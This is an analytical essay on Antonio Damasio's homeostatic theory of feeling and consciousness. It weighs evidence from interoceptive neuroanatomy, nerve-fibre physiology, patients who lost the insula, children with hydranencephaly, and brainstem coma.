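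But the wider definition makes the theory harder to test. If pleasure tracks only what keeps the body within its survival limits, a second helping of cake should lose its appeal after a large meal. If it still tastes wonderful, that counts against the theory. Once homeostasis includes surplus and growth, neither reaction tests the theory, because pleasure can be explained as the body laying down reserves and disgust as a sign that the body has had enough.

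Flourishing could still be part of a testable theory if researchers measured it without asking people how they feel. They might use energy reserves, the speed of recovery from infection, or how quickly blood pressure settles after a shock. Damasio's remark that people *feel* robustness as flourishing implies that robustness is distinct from the feeling, so he seems able to take this approach. The theory would then predict that of two people with equally normal blood chemistry, the one with more physical reserve tends to feel better. Researchers would also have to decide what timescale to use and whether reproduction counts as flourishing when it leaves the parent with less energy and sleep. Without such choices, the claim that we feel good when we flourish may be circular, because "flourishing" could just mean feeling good.

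The two meanings of homeostasis also produce different accounts of well-being. In Closer To Truth's *Damasio's Homeostatic Feelings and Emergence of Consciousness*, feelings represent how far the organism is from its ideal state, homeostasis, so well-being would mean having reached that state. Singer and Damasio, however, classify well-being as a positive deviation from physiological balance. Blood concentration cannot deviate positively, because blood that is too dilute is also dangerous. A positive deviation makes sense only on a scale where more is better, at least up to a point, such as energy reserves or resilience.

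### Deviations or an unbroken stream?

Singer and Damasio say that homeostatic feelings emerge when the body deviates significantly from balance. Later in the same paper, they say that a continuous stream of these feelings forms the basis of an uninterrupted sense of self. These statements are hard to reconcile. The body of a healthy, rested, well-fed person in a mild room does not deviate significantly from balance, so that person should have no homeostatic feelings and therefore no sense of self.

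Part of the difficulty comes from the word "continuous". Singer and Damasio's main example is the feeling of illness during an infection, which grows stronger as the infection worsens and lasts until it clears. The feeling is continuous in the sense that it is sustained and graded, unlike the perception of a sudden noise. But it ends when the patient recovers, so a self that depended only on such feelings would have gaps.

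Background well-being is the obvious candidate to fill the gaps, but only if it means something different from what Damasio usually means by well-being. Damasio and Damasio list well-being with hunger, pain and malaise among the "salient fluctuations". They put states near metabolic equilibrium in a separate category, "feelings of life/existence". Choe Lab's *Feelings are the source of consciousness* (2023) quotes a passage that gives breathing and body temperature as examples. These feelings are essentially the primordial feelings of 2010. The texts are consistent if they run through all of waking life and the remark about significant deviations applies only to conspicuous feelings.

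This reading conflicts with Damasio and Carvalho's hypothesis that small disturbances stay silent and large ones become conscious. Feelings of existence occur when there is hardly any disturbance, so in their case the size of a deviation can't be what makes a body map felt. *The nature of feelings* (Damasio and Carvalho, 2013) may allow another explanation. It lists the intensity of whatever the brain is mapping, and how awake the person is, as likely conditions for feeling. A steady heartbeat and regular breathing generate plenty of signals even when nothing is wrong. On that view, feeling depends on the strength of the signal rather than its distance from normal, which would be a different hypothesis from the one about disturbances.

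It is also difficult to show that the stream exists. In *Consciousness begins with feeling, not thinking*, Damasio and Damasio invite readers to pause and notice what they are feeling, and suggest that someone who finds no hunger or stress may still find a simple sense of existing. Many people probably will, but checking for a feeling might produce it, just as opening a fridge turns on its light. The 1999 example of a person who suddenly notices their anxiety is consistent with either explanation. The person may have been feeling anxious all along without attending to it, as Damasio's later view requires, or their body may have been tense for an hour and the feeling may have begun when they noticed.

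Even if a stream of feelings lasts all day, it stops in dreamless sleep, so it can't by itself explain why someone wakes up as the same person. Memory presumably explains that. Feelings of existence could at most provide a sense of self from moment to moment while a person is awake, and Damasio claims only this for them in his 2010 description.

### From the body's interior to a subject

Damasio argues that feelings supply subjectivity, starting from the claim that everything we feel corresponds to a state of the body's interior. This claim follows partly from his narrow use of the word "feel". He supports the rest of it with examples such as thirst and pain, and it is plausible for those.

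He then points out that the nervous system is part of the same organism whose interior it maps. This anatomical argument is sound, because a person's vagus nerve carries signals only from their own stomach, whereas their eyes can see anybody's hand. Bodily feelings therefore contain information about the organism that has them.

Damasio next moves from information about an organism to a sense that the organism is *me*, a step he mostly asserts. In the 2021 extract, he writes that homeostatic feelings identify the mind with the body "unequivocally, no extra reasoning or calculation needed". But the reflex that steadies blood pressure also uses signals from a single body, and it is unfelt, so signals about one's own interior are not enough to produce a sense of ownership.

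Damasio can reply that homeostatic feelings differ from the reflex because they are "spontaneously conscious". The distinction is fair, but it assumes that the body's state is already an experience for someone. He supports this assumption mainly with the disputed claim that feelings could not guide behaviour unless they were conscious.

The idea that a feeling comes with its owner is partly right, since a person in pain doesn't have to work out whose pain it is. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued in 1968, however, that the same is true of seeing a canary. I may be wrong that the bird is a canary, but I can't correctly notice that someone sees it and mistakenly think that person is me. If he is right, ownership comes with experience in general, and bodily feelings may have no special role in supplying it.

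Lundh has another reason to doubt that homeostatic feelings are enough to identify a body as mine. He distinguishes between *being* a body, which involves feeling it from within, and *having* a body, which involves seeing and touching it as one object among others. He suggests that a full sense of "my body" needs both, and that Damasio applies the idea of perspective to the outside world but not clearly to the body.

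Damasio still has to explain how owning a body leads to owning sights and thoughts. Damasio and Damasio propose that when an organism combines feelings with images of its surroundings, it gains a perspective in which the felt organism is the subject. They argue well that the senses provide a standpoint, because eyes and ears sit in particular places on the body. But a camera has a standpoint too, and feelings are supposed to add someone who occupies it. In their essay on feeling and thinking, the Damasios say that feelings "illuminate" the rest of the mind with consciousness, but this metaphor doesn't explain how they do so. Damasio also rejects the idea that tying mental contents together is enough to make them conscious, so he needs to explain why tying them to a feeling is different. He answers that a feeling brings knowledge of the owner, which is the same claim he earlier asserted without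 argument.

The argument also depends heavily on how Damasio and Damasio define consciousness. They say it occurs when an organism's mind spontaneously identifies its contents as belonging to that organism. Anyone who accepts this definition will agree that explaining ownership explains consciousness. Many philosophers instead use the word to mean that there is any experience at all, whether or not it seems to belong to anyone. Damasio wrote in 2021 that if we lost the conscious component of our mental states, images would still flow through our minds, unconnected to us as individuals. By his definition, those images would be unconscious. If they would still involve experience, then some experience doesn't depend on ownership, and a theory of ownership can't fully explain consciousness.

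## How does the nervous system map the body's interior?

Damasio's arguments about feeling and ownership assume that the brain keeps a fairly detailed, current map of the body's insides. Physiologists know a good deal about how signals from the organs reach the brain and where they go next. Damasio and his colleagues also propose, more speculatively, that the thin, slow fibres carrying most of these signals are unusually open to the chemistry around them, and that this openness helps produce feeling.

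### Sensors in the tissues and the blood

A full stomach, a lack of oxygen and an inflamed lung are different physical events, so the body needs several kinds of sensor. Singer and Damasio list six on the sensory fibres of the vagus nerve:

| Receptor | What it detects | Some of its locations |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanoreceptor | Stretching of an organ | Gut, lungs, heart and blood vessels |
| Chemoreceptor | Oxygen, carbon dioxide, acidity, glucose, insulin | Liver, kidneys, gut |
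| Metaboreceptor | By-products of metabolism, such as lactate | Skeletal muscle |
| Thermoreceptor | Internal temperature | Gut, deep tissues |
| Nociceptor | Irritation, inflammation, painful stimuli | Oesophagus, lungs |
| Osmoreceptor | Concentration of fluids | Gut, liver |

Other cells often detect a change in the body before nerve endings respond. As Wang and Chang (2023) explain in *The Coding Logic of Interoception*, vagal endings in the intestine never touch the food. Cells in the gut lining detect sugar, fat or toxins and release hormones and neurotransmitters, which the nerve endings respond to. In the carotid body, a small organ beside the main artery of the neck, one type of cell responds to both low oxygen and low glucose, and its response to the two together is greater than the sum of its responses to each. So the body combines some signals before any nerve carries them to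 the brain.

Some molecules reach the brain through the bloodstream instead. They enter at the circumventricular organs, small structures with leaky vessels beside the brain's fluid-filled ventricles. Two of these organs, in the lamina terminalis, are involved in thirst. Another, the area postrema in the lower brainstem, can trigger vomiting when it detects a toxin. It also receives fibres from the vagus nerve, so it can combine signals from the blood and the gut.

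### Two nerve routes to the brain

The vagus nerve runs from most organs in the chest and abdomen directly to the brainstem. The other main route passes through the spinal cord, where fibres from almost every tissue end in lamina I, the outermost layer of the cord's rear grey matter. Neurons there pass on signals about pain, temperature, blood flow, acidity and the state of the muscles. The bladder, rectum and reproductive organs depend entirely on spinal nerves, because the vagus does not reach them.

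Singer and Damasio suggest that the vagus mostly carries routine information about regulation, while the spinal route carries urgent signals about damage. Wang and Chang describe a similar division but say it has many exceptions. For example, spinal fibres from the gut help to control appetite, and vagal fibres from the airways contribute to coughing and asthma. So the division is at best a rough guide to which feelings depend on which nerve.

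*A multidimensional coding architecture of the vagal interoceptive system* traced 11 vagal pathways in mice, each defined by an organ, a tissue layer and a type of stimulus. All 11 reached several regions of the brainstem, and most of those regions received signals from many pathways, so the mapping is not one-to-one.

### How the brainstem sorts the organs

Most vagal sensory fibres end in the nucleus tractus solitarius (NTS), a long column of neurons in the lower brainstem. According to *The nucleus tractus solitarii across vertebrates*, the front part of the NTS handles taste, the middle part handles the throat and upper airway, and the rear part handles the heart, lungs and gut.

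In *A brainstem map for visceral sensations*, Ran, Boettcher and colleagues (2022) recorded activity in the rear part of the NTS in anaesthetised mice. They made neurons there produce a protein that glows when the cell is active, which let them record about 2,800 neurons at once. They inflated small balloons in the mouth, stomach and intestine, and ran water through the larynx. Of 1,133 neurons that responded, 89.8 per cent responded to only one organ.

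Neurons for the same organ also tended to lie together, in an order that roughly followed the body from the mouth downwards. Their grouping depended more on the organ than on distance along the body. The stomach and the duodenum, the first part of the intestine, had clearly separate groups of neurons, although the stretched areas were only about 3 mm apart. But the neurons for the duodenum mixed with those for parts of the intestine 40 and 90 mm further along.

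Different kinds of signal from one organ often activated the same neurons. About 42 per cent of the neurons that responded to glucose in the duodenum also responded to stretch there. Most of the neurons that responded to water in the larynx also responded to salt and acid, which makes sense because the airway needs protection from all three.

The NTS does some of this sorting itself. The vagal neurons that serve different organs are mixed together in their ganglion, the cluster of cell bodies outside the brain. When Ran and colleagues blocked inhibition between neurons in the NTS, many cells began to respond to several organs, and the average correlation between responses to different organs rose from −0.12 to 0.42. Inhibition therefore keeps the stomach's signal distinct from the intestine's, much as it sharpens edges in vision.

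Gasparini, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular Ontology Predicts Output Connections From the Nucleus of the Solitary Tract*, object to emphasizing position so much. They traced the outputs of genetically distinct types of NTS neuron in mice and found that no two types had the same pattern. One type, which increases the appetite for salt, lies in almost the same place as another but sends its fibres to different targets. The two findings seem compatible to me if a neuron's position mostly reflects which organ excites it and its genetic type determines where it sends its signal.

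The reflex that steadies blood pressure also runs through the NTS, though we don't feel it. When pressure rises, stretch receptors in the artery walls excite the NTS, which slows the heart and relaxes blood vessels through other brainstem centres.

### From the upper brainstem to the cortex

The parabrachial nucleus, higher in the brainstem, receives signals from both the NTS and the spinal cord. Damasio and Carvalho thought this nucleus and the nearby periaqueductal grey were the lowest places where the brain could assemble an integrated map of the whole body, so they considered both strong candidates for the neural basis of feeling.

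Recent animal work makes the parabrachial nucleus look less like a single map. Gasparini and colleagues found that fibres from the NTS mostly avoided the parts of the nucleus that receive temperature and pain signals from the spinal cord. Kim, Lee and Oh (2026), in *Brainstem enkephalinergic neural circuit underlying cold-induced pain relief in mice*, recorded separate sets of neurons in the nucleus, one responding to cold and the other to both painful heat and pinching. They stimulated only the tail, because earlier studies had found that the nucleus does not arrange such signals by body location.

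The nucleus also contains neurons that respond to many kinds of threat. *Pain Perception and Modulation* describes them as a general alarm system with connections to the amygdala and, through the thalamus, to the insula. Such an alarm can be useful because it doesn't distinguish between threats. An integrated map is still possible, since the parabrachial nucleus and the periaqueductal grey connect with each other in both directions, but the evidence for separate channels is more direct than the evidence for a map of the whole body.

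The periaqueductal grey, which surrounds a narrow fluid-filled channel in the midbrain, helps to organise defensive behaviour and can turn pain signals up or down. Kim and colleagues showed how a signal from the body can alter pain through this region. When they artificially activated the parabrachial neurons that respond to cold, mice tolerated more pressure on their paws and reacted more slowly to heat, but became more sensitive to cold. The neurons released enkephalin, one of the body's own opioids, into the periaqueductal grey, and a drug that blocks opioid receptors there weakened the effect.

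That may be part of the reason a burnt hand feels better under a cold tap, though the experiment measured reactions rather than feelings. The experiment also shows that the brainstem does more than pass signals upwards, since a signal about one condition of the body can change how strongly the nervous system responds to another.

The thalamus passes many bodily signals to the cortex, including some from lamina I that bypass the brainstem nuclei. Vagal signals also reach parts of the thalamus involved in emotion. In *Paraventricular thalamic neurons respond to vagus nerve activation and modulate anxious behavior*, Xie, Yamakawa and colleagues (2026) stimulated the left vagus nerve of mice and found that some neurons in the paraventricular thalamus fired more while others fired less.

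The insula, a region of cortex folded deep inside each hemisphere, also contains a coarse map of the organs. Activity at its rear closely follows the actual temperature of a cool stimulus, according to the studies Wang and Chang review. People's ratings of how cool the stimulus feels relate to activity in the middle of the insula, and more strongly to activity at the front. This suggests that, from rear to front, the insula gradually combines a bodily reading with other information. Brain imaging can't show whether feeling depends on the insula, so answering that question requires evidence from people with brain damage.

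Human imaging also shows much less detail than the mouse experiments. *Whole-brain, all-optical interrogation of neuronal dynamics underlying gut and vascular interoception* points out that methods covering the whole brain often miss the activity of single cells, while those that record single cells usually cover only part of the brain. For now, most of the fine detail comes from animals, which cannot report how they feel.

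### Fibres without insulation

Damasio and Carvalho proposed in 2013 that feeling arises partly from the individual fibres of this system. About 80 per cent of the fibres in the vagus have no myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds up nerve signals, and most of the others have only a little. The lamina I pathway also relies on unmyelinated and lightly myelinated fibres. Such fibres conduct signals at about 1 to 8 metres per second, compared with 14 to 60 for the well-myelinated fibres that carry signals such as fine touch. At one metre per second, a signal from the stomach takes nearly half a second to reach the brain.

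It seems odd that such important signals travel so slowly. One possible explanation is that myelin takes energy to make and maintain, and isn't worth that energy on very thin fibres. Another is that hunger signals don't need to travel quickly, though this explains pain less well. Damasio and Carvalho favour a third explanation, that myelin would stop the fibre from sensing its surroundings. Some unmyelinated fibres have receptors for substances such as serotonin and ATP (a molecule cells use for energy and signalling) along their length as well as at their tips, so they can sample more tissue than fibres that sense only at their ends.

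Singer and Damasio develop this idea using two forms of non-synaptic signalling. At a typical synapse, one neuron releases a chemical across a tiny gap to a specific partner. In *volume transmission*, one of the two non-synaptic forms, the chemical spreads through the fluid between cells and affects any cell within range that has the right receptor. Its source can be a neuron, a blood vessel or an immune cell. The effect depends on the chemical's concentration, how far it diffuses and how long it lasts. A small dose might shift a fibre's voltage slightly without making it fire, changing how it responds to its next signal.

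*Ephaptic coupling* works through electric fields. When a nerve impulse travels along a fibre, charged particles cross its membrane and change the voltage of the surrounding fluid, which can make a neighbouring fibre slightly more or less likely to fire. The effect is strongest when fibres lie close together with little insulation. Unmyelinated vagal fibres are arranged this way because supporting cells hold them in tight groups called Remak bundles.

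Singer and Damasio conclude that the body and the nervous system "comingle", with "one literally sliding onto the other", whereas vision and hearing produce something more like a sketch of the world. Their best example is the circumventricular organs, where molecules from the blood enter the brain tissue.

I think "comingle" overstates what happens in a nerve. A vagal fibre keeps its membrane, and serotonin affects it by binding to a receptor. Odour molecules affect cells in the nose in much the same way, and we don't describe that as the nose merging with what it smells. Interoception is distinctive because the body both produces the signal and responds to it, often through the same chemicals. Whether this could explain why anything is felt is a separate question.

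### Does a feeling need enough fibres?

Damasio and Carvalho hypothesise that people feel only large disturbances. This is a recruitment model, in which a disturbance becomes conscious once it activates enough of these fibres. The number of fibres firing together from one place indicates how large the disturbance is, and the brain's body maps show where it is.

Damasio and Carvalho also suggest that the fibres synchronise their activity, perhaps through ephaptic coupling, and that this synchrony combines changes in single cells into a feeling. They borrowed the idea from theories of cognition in which neurons that fire in sync have a larger combined effect.

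Ran and colleagues' experiment supports part of the model. As they inflated a mouse's stomach further, more NTS neurons responded. But each neuron also responded more strongly, so the number of active cells is only part of the signal. The mice were deeply anaesthetised and presumably felt nothing, even when the balloon held three times the volume of a normal meal, so recruiting many NTS neurons is not enough to produce a feeling. This is consistent with Damasio and Carvalho's view, since they list wakefulness as a likely condition for feeling.

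The type of fibre also matters. In *A distributed coding logic for thermosensation and inflammatory pain*, Ghitani, von Buchholtz and colleagues (2025) studied the sensory neurons that supply the cheek. They found that gentle touch and heat activated completely separate neurons, while heat and painful pressure both activated a broad range of pain-sensing neurons. A firm stroke and a burn may therefore differ more in which fibres they activate than in how many.

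People feel a pinprick on a tiny patch of skin at once, but their blood pressure can reach dangerous levels without causing any feeling. However, pressure receptors adapt when the rise lasts, which may weaken their signal. *Gut sensing of food ingredients and interoception‐mediated regulation of feeding* lists blood pressure and blood glucose among the signals that reach the brain without entering awareness.

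Damasio and Carvalho could give each type of fibre its own threshold, low for pain and very high for blood pressure. The model would then fit these cases, but the thresholds, rather than the number of fibres, would explain why some conditions are felt and others aren't. The thresholds would then need their own explanation. The model seems most plausible as an account of how one kind of feeling, such as fullness, begins and grows stronger.

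### How strong is the case for ephaptic signalling?

Singer and Damasio consider ephaptic signalling in the interoceptive system plausible but say it still needs confirmation. Some direct evidence comes from related nerves. In 1985, Meyer, Raja and Campbell reported that impulses in some unmyelinated fibres of a monkey's peripheral nerve were coupled with impulses in others. Damage to myelin can also produce ephaptic signals where none occurred before, which supports the idea that insulation normally prevents them.

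Computer models give different estimates of how strong the effect would be. *Finite Element Simulation of Ionic Electrodiffusion in Cellular Geometries* simulated a bundle of nine unmyelinated fibres and stimulated the middle one. The voltage of a neighbouring fibre changed by only 1 to 2 millivolts, too little to make it fire. But *Experimental and theoretical probe on mechano- and chemosensory integration* describes a model of the olfactory nerve by Bokil and colleagues in which an impulse in one fibre could set off all the others in its bundle.

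Such strong coupling would be a problem in the vagus. If an impulse from the stomach set off neighbouring fibres from the lungs and intestine, the brain could not tell which organ needed attention. Yet nearly nine-tenths of the responsive neurons in Ran and colleagues' experiment responded to a single organ. Inhibition in the NTS may remove some interference between fibres, but it would be unlikely to recover information already lost in the nerve. Receptors along the length of a fibre raise a similar problem, because the brain could mistake an impulse that begins halfway along a stomach fibre for one from the stomach.

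Weak coupling avoids this problem and could still affect timing. Schmidt and Knösche (2022) say in *Modelling the effect of ephaptic coupling on spike propagation* that experiments and theory show that ephaptic coupling synchronises impulses in peripheral nerves and slows them. The recruitment model needs only synchrony, so small effects might be enough.

But ephaptic coupling and its influence on timing are not specific to bodily feeling. *Ephaptic coupling in white matter fibre bundles modulates axonal transmission delays* modelled it in the fibres that connect distant parts of the brain, where stronger stimulation made impulses arrive sooner. Capllonch-Juan and Sepulveda (2020), in *Modelling the effects of ephaptic coupling on selectivity and response patterns*, modelled it between myelinated fibres in a peripheral nerve. Han and colleagues (2018), whom Singer and Damasio cite, showed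 that it helps neurons fire together in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement.

### Do unmyelinated fibres belong to feeling?

Many unmyelinated fibres serve functions other than sensing the body's interior, and many interoceptive fibres are insulated with myelin. These exceptions count against the idea that a lack of myelin is what suits a fibre to feeling.

The olfactory nerve, which senses the outside world, consists of tightly packed unmyelinated fibres. Many outgoing fibres of the sympathetic nervous system, which make blood vessels tighten and sweat glands work, also lack myelin. *Neuropeptides and the Nodes of Ranvier in Cranial Headaches* notes that these fibres lie in the same kind of Remak bundle as pain fibres. The cerebellum has enormous numbers of unmyelinated fibres too. Conversely, most stretch receptors in the airways, which sense the body's interior,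 have myelinated fibres, according to Wang and Chang, although their branching tips are unmyelinated.

Damasio and his colleagues could reply that unmyelinated fibres are necessary for feeling but not sufficient. Smell and sweating would then not contradict the theory, which would require only that every feeling depdo on unmyelinated fibres somewhere. The airway receptors are a slightly stronger objection if they contribute to the feeling of breathing, which Damasio counts among the feelings of existence. The reply also means that the lack of myelin explains only a small part of feeling, because pain fibres and sympathetic fibres must differ in where their signals go and what the brain does with them.

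### Analogue and digital

Singer and Damasio call the graded signalling of their "feeling mind" mainly "analogue" and the discrete signalling of their "modern mind" mainly "digital". A dimmer switch is analogue in this sense, and an ordinary light switch is digital.

The difficulty is that unmyelinated fibres also use all-or-nothing impulses, and over long distances they have to. A voltage change too small to trigger an impulse fades along a fibre approximately as

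V(x) = V₀e^(−x/λ),

where V₀ is the initial change, x is the distance travelled and λ is the distance over which the change falls to about 37 per cent of its size. In a very thin unmyelinated fibre, λ is typically a millimetre or less. With a λ of 1 mm, a change of 5 millivolts shrinks to about 0.0002 millivolts after a single centimetre. The stomach is dozens of centimetres from the brainstem, so the news has to travel there as impulses.

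Small graded changes could still matter close to where they occur. They might make a fibre more likely to fire or, near its end in the brain, change how much neurotransmitter it releases. Singer and Damasio accept that some neurons carry both analogue and digital signals, but so do the systems they call digital. The light-sensitive cells of the eye respond with smoothly varying voltages rather than impulses, and neurons throughout the cortex add up graded inputs before they fire. Firing rate also varies by degrees in both myelinated and unmyelinated fibres.

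Interoception isn't always slow and continuous. Ran and colleagues found 1,244 NTS neurons that responded to one standard stretch of the stomach. Just over half adapted rapidly, so they mainly signalled changes in the stomach rather than how full it was.

The contrast may still describe a real tendency. Chemicals in the blood usually change more slowly than a visual scene, so the system that monitors them can work with slower, more diffuse signals. But analogue and digital signalling occur at different steps within the same pathways, in vision as well as in hunger, so they don't divide the nervous system into a feeling mind and a modern one.

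## Which parts of the brain does feeling depend on?

The brain maps the body's interior several times, from the lower brainstem to the front of the insula, and neuroscientists disagree about where a map becomes a feeling. A. D. Craig argued that this happens in the anterior insula. Damasio thinks feelings begin in the upper brainstem and that the cortex refines them. Some people who have lost the insula still feel pain, which is strong evidence against Craig's view, but showing that the brainstem can produce feelings without the cortex is much harder. Jaak Panksepp doubted that feelings come from body maps at all and traced them to circuits that generate action.

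### Craig's case for the insula

Craig based his case on how the insula combines bodily signals with other information from rear to front. By 2009 he could cite imaging studies that found activity at the front of the insula during thirst, breathlessness, itching, orgasm, romantic love, disgust and indignation. In one study of painful heat, activity at the rear tracked the strength of the heat, while activity at the front tracked how painful people judged it to be. In another, volunteers who empathized with a loved one in pain showed activity at the front but not at the rear.

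Craig concluded that the anterior insula may be the basis of human awareness in general. The anterior cingulate cortex is nearly always active at the same time. He suggested that the insula supplies the feeling in an emotion and the cingulate supplies the motivation to act.

The anterior insula responded when people looked at photographs of themselves, estimated short intervals of time and heard a mistimed note in a familiar tune. A region that helps direct attention to whatever matters at the moment would respond in much the same way, so this range of findings is weak support for Craig's conclusion that all awareness rests on bodily feeling.

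For *Subcortical and cortical brain activity during the feeling of self-generated emotions* (2000), Damasio's group used PET scans to track blood flow in the brains of forty-one healthy people while they relived episodes of sadness, happiness, anger or fear from their own lives. The researchers predicted activity in regions that map or regulate the body, including the somatosensory cortices and the upper brainstem, and they found it. This fits Damasio's theory but doesn't favour the brainstem over the cortex. It also doesn't show whether the brainstem was regulating the body or sensing it. Someone who relives a fright may have a racing heart, and the same small area of brainstem both drives the heart and receives signals from it.

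### Two men without an insula

Brain damage can show whether a region is necessary for feeling, which imaging can't. *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula* (Damasio, Damasio and Tranel, 2013) describes a patient who lost both insulae to herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection that kills brain tissue. He still felt pain, pleasure, itch, hunger, thirst and a full bladder, as well as happiness, sadness and compassion. He should have felt none of these if the insula were the sole source of feeling. He also had a firm sense of himself. He replied "I'd say you've gone blind and deaf" when asked what he would say if told that he wasn't there, in an interview reproduced in *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits*.

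The evidence about this man's pain was anecdotal, but Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, measured pain in a second man, known as Roger. The same disease had destroyed 90 per cent of his insula, 99 per cent of his anterior cingulate cortex and all of his amygdala. On four days he put a hand into water at 33 °C, then put the same hand into water at 0 °C. A curtain hid the tank, and nobody told him which water to expect.

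Roger rated the warm water at or near zero for pain. His ratings reached the top of a ten-point scale in three of the four cold tests and 8.7 in the fourth. He pulled his hand out after 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men, though most of them were much younger. He also winced and shouted, and his heart sped up. His pain seemed, if anything, excessive, so Feinstein and colleagues suggest that the missing regions normally help to restrain pain.

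These two cases make it very unlikely that feeling requires an insula, but they don't show that feeling can occur without the cortex. Roger's primary somatosensory cortex was intact on both sides, and his brain had had more than twenty years to reorganise since the infection. Feinstein and colleagues argue that any recovery would prove that the lost regions were dispensable. That is right for those regions, but if another part of the cortex took over their function, feeling may still need some cortex.

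Damasio and Carvalho write that damage to the somatosensory areas has little effect on sensing pain and temperature, and that monkeys and people with extensive damage on both sides remain very emotional. But the patients without insulae kept their somatosensory cortex, and those with somatosensory damage kept at least part of it, so this evidence cannot show what would happen if someone lost every candidate region at once.

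The insula does influence how strongly people feel. In *The Insula and Evaluative Processes*, patients with insula damage rated both pleasant and unpleasant pictures as less arousing than patients with damage elsewhere did, and gave much less extreme ratings of pleasantness. But Roger's pain was exaggerated, so the insula doesn't simply amplify feelings. Damasio and Carvalho think it makes finer distinctions between bodily states than the brainstem can, and connects feelings with memory, language and reasoning.

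### Children born without most of the cortex

Hydranencephaly comes closer to a test of the brainstem on its own. In this rare condition, fluid fills most of the space where the cerebral hemispheres would normally be. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker used it in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007) to argue that the brainstem is an integral part of the mechanism of consciousness.

Merker joined an internet group for parents and carers of these children and read more than 26,000 of their messages. In 2004 he spent a week with five families and recorded four hours of video. The children were between ten months and five years old. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* quotes his account of how they smiled and laughed, and fussed, cried and arched their backs when they disliked something. They responded differently to familiar people and preferred particular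 toys and tunes. Some had apparently learned to work a switch that turned on a favourite toy. Several had absence seizures, brief lapses of responsiveness, and their parents could easily tell when a child had "gone" and when the child was back.

Ing, Uttarwar and colleagues (2024), in *Consciousness, Cortex, and Neuropsychoanalysis*, defend the cortical view by arguing that people described as born "without a cortex" usually have some. They attribute the condition to a blockage of both carotid arteries, probably late in the first three months of pregnancy. By then other arteries have begun to supply the back of the brain, so most case reports describe some surviving occipital cortex, and often remnants elsewhere. A scan of one 16-year-old showed these remnants taking up glucose, as working tissue does. A fetal brain can also reorganise far more than an adult's, so a small piece of cortex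 might take on unusual functions.

This objection is hard to dismiss without scans of the children Merker met. But occipital cortex normally handles vision, so a damaged remnant of it seems unlikely to produce all of a child's delight in a familiar voice.

A second difficulty is that, in Damasio's terminology, a smile or a cry is part of an action programme rather than a feeling. The children's learning and preferences are better evidence of feeling than their facial expressions, because they suggest that some outcomes matter to the child. But an unfelt process could also reinforce a movement. The observations make it plausible that these children have feelings, and give their carers good reason to assume so, but they don't prove that the brainstem alone produces those feelings.

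### Brainstem strokes and coma

Damasio's other main argument is that damage to a small part of the brainstem abolishes consciousness. In *Neuroanatomical correlates of brainstem coma*, Parvizi and Damasio (2003) examined MRI scans of 47 people with brainstem strokes and mapped the damaged areas onto a single reference brainstem. They were interested in the tegmentum, the part of the brainstem behind the large motor pathways.

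| Group | Patients | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| No coma | 29 | Outside the tegmentum |
| No coma | 9 | Very small part of the tegmentum, on one side |
| Coma | 9 | Tegmentum, on both sides in 7 patients |

In four of the coma patients, the tegmental damage was confined to the pons, so coma doesn't require damage to the midbrain above it. The lesions overlapped most in an area that included the parabrachial nucleus, which Damasio considers a body-mapping centre. This area also included the locus coeruleus and the raphe nuclei, which help to control wakefulness, and the white matter between these structures. Damage towards the front of the brainstem can instead cause locked-in syndrome, in which people are almost completely paralysed but still think and feel.

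Damasio told Nautilus that his group had studied many patients with complete loss of consciousness and that "every single one" had brainstem damage. He accepts that large cortical lesions impair consciousness, but says that brainstem damage eradicates it. The 2003 series can't establish this general contrast, because Parvizi and Damasio chose only people with brainstem strokes. Prolonged lack of oxygen can destroy much of the cortex and thalamus while leaving enough of the brainstem for patients to breathe, open their eyes and cycle between sleep and waking. Many such patients never show any sign of awareness. The two sides disagree about whether some of them still have simple feelings.

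### Does the brainstem make feelings or only keep people awake?

The neuroscientist Christof Koch calls the deep brainstem nuclei "enablers" of consciousness that don't provide its contents. On this view, brainstem damage removes feeling because it removes the wakefulness that every ordinary experience needs. A person in a coma caused by damage to the pons doesn't see anything either, but researchers don't conclude from this that the pons produces visual experience.

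The coma scans can't settle this, because the strokes damaged wakefulness centres and body-mapping centres together. Four of the coma patients died after developing very high temperatures without an infection. Their deaths illustrate how close regulation and wakefulness centres are in the pons, as one would expect from Damasio's theory, but also how many functions a single stroke can remove.

The brainstem may also support consciousness partly through its connections with the cortex. *A human brain network derived from coma causing brainstem lesions* identified a small area of the pons where injury is associated with coma. In healthy adults, activity there correlates with activity in the anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate. In patients with disorders of consciousness, the connection between those two cortical regions was disrupted more than other brain networks were. These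 findings seem to support Craig, but the network can't be indispensable to consciousness, because Roger had lost nearly all of both cortical regions and could still talk, joke and complain about cold water. It may still contribute to consciousness in an intact brain.

Mark Solms, a South African neuropsychologist who wrote *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, argues that arousal from the upper brainstem already feels like something, and he rejects the distinction between enabling consciousness and providing its contents. He cites the children with hydranencephaly, and patients who report strong emotions when surgeons electrically stimulate deep brain structures. He also notes that drugs acting on serotonin, dopamine and noradrenaline, which brainstem nuclei supply to much of the brain, alter mood and anxiety.

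Stimulating deep brain structures, or acting on them with drugs, can change what someone feels. But the patients studied also have a cortex that receives signals from these structures, so the feeling could depend on both. Solms also argues that the cortex can't be conscious without the brainstem, while the brainstem can be conscious without the cortex. He calls this a double dissociation, but it is a one-way dependence. The claim that the brainstem can be conscious without the cortex rests largely on disputed evidence from animals and children with little or no cortex.

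The most useful evidence would come from damage that removed feeling but left wakefulness intact. In *When does consciousness arise?*, Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull (2026) argue that damage to the periaqueductal grey can do this. In their scheme, a network of arousal nuclei keeps an organism awake, and the periaqueductal grey makes waking life pleasant or unpleasant. They cite research in which damage confined to the periaqueductal grey left animals awake but emotionally expressionless, with an "affective blank stare". More extensive damage on both sides removed almost every outward sign of consciousness in several species.

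If animals in the first group felt nothing, the wakefulness objection would be much weaker. But the periaqueductal grey organises freezing, flight and vocal calls, so an animal with damage there might still have feelings but be unable to express them. People with locked-in syndrome, for example, can have feelings that their faces don't show. A human patient with such damage who could still speak or signal would be far more informative.

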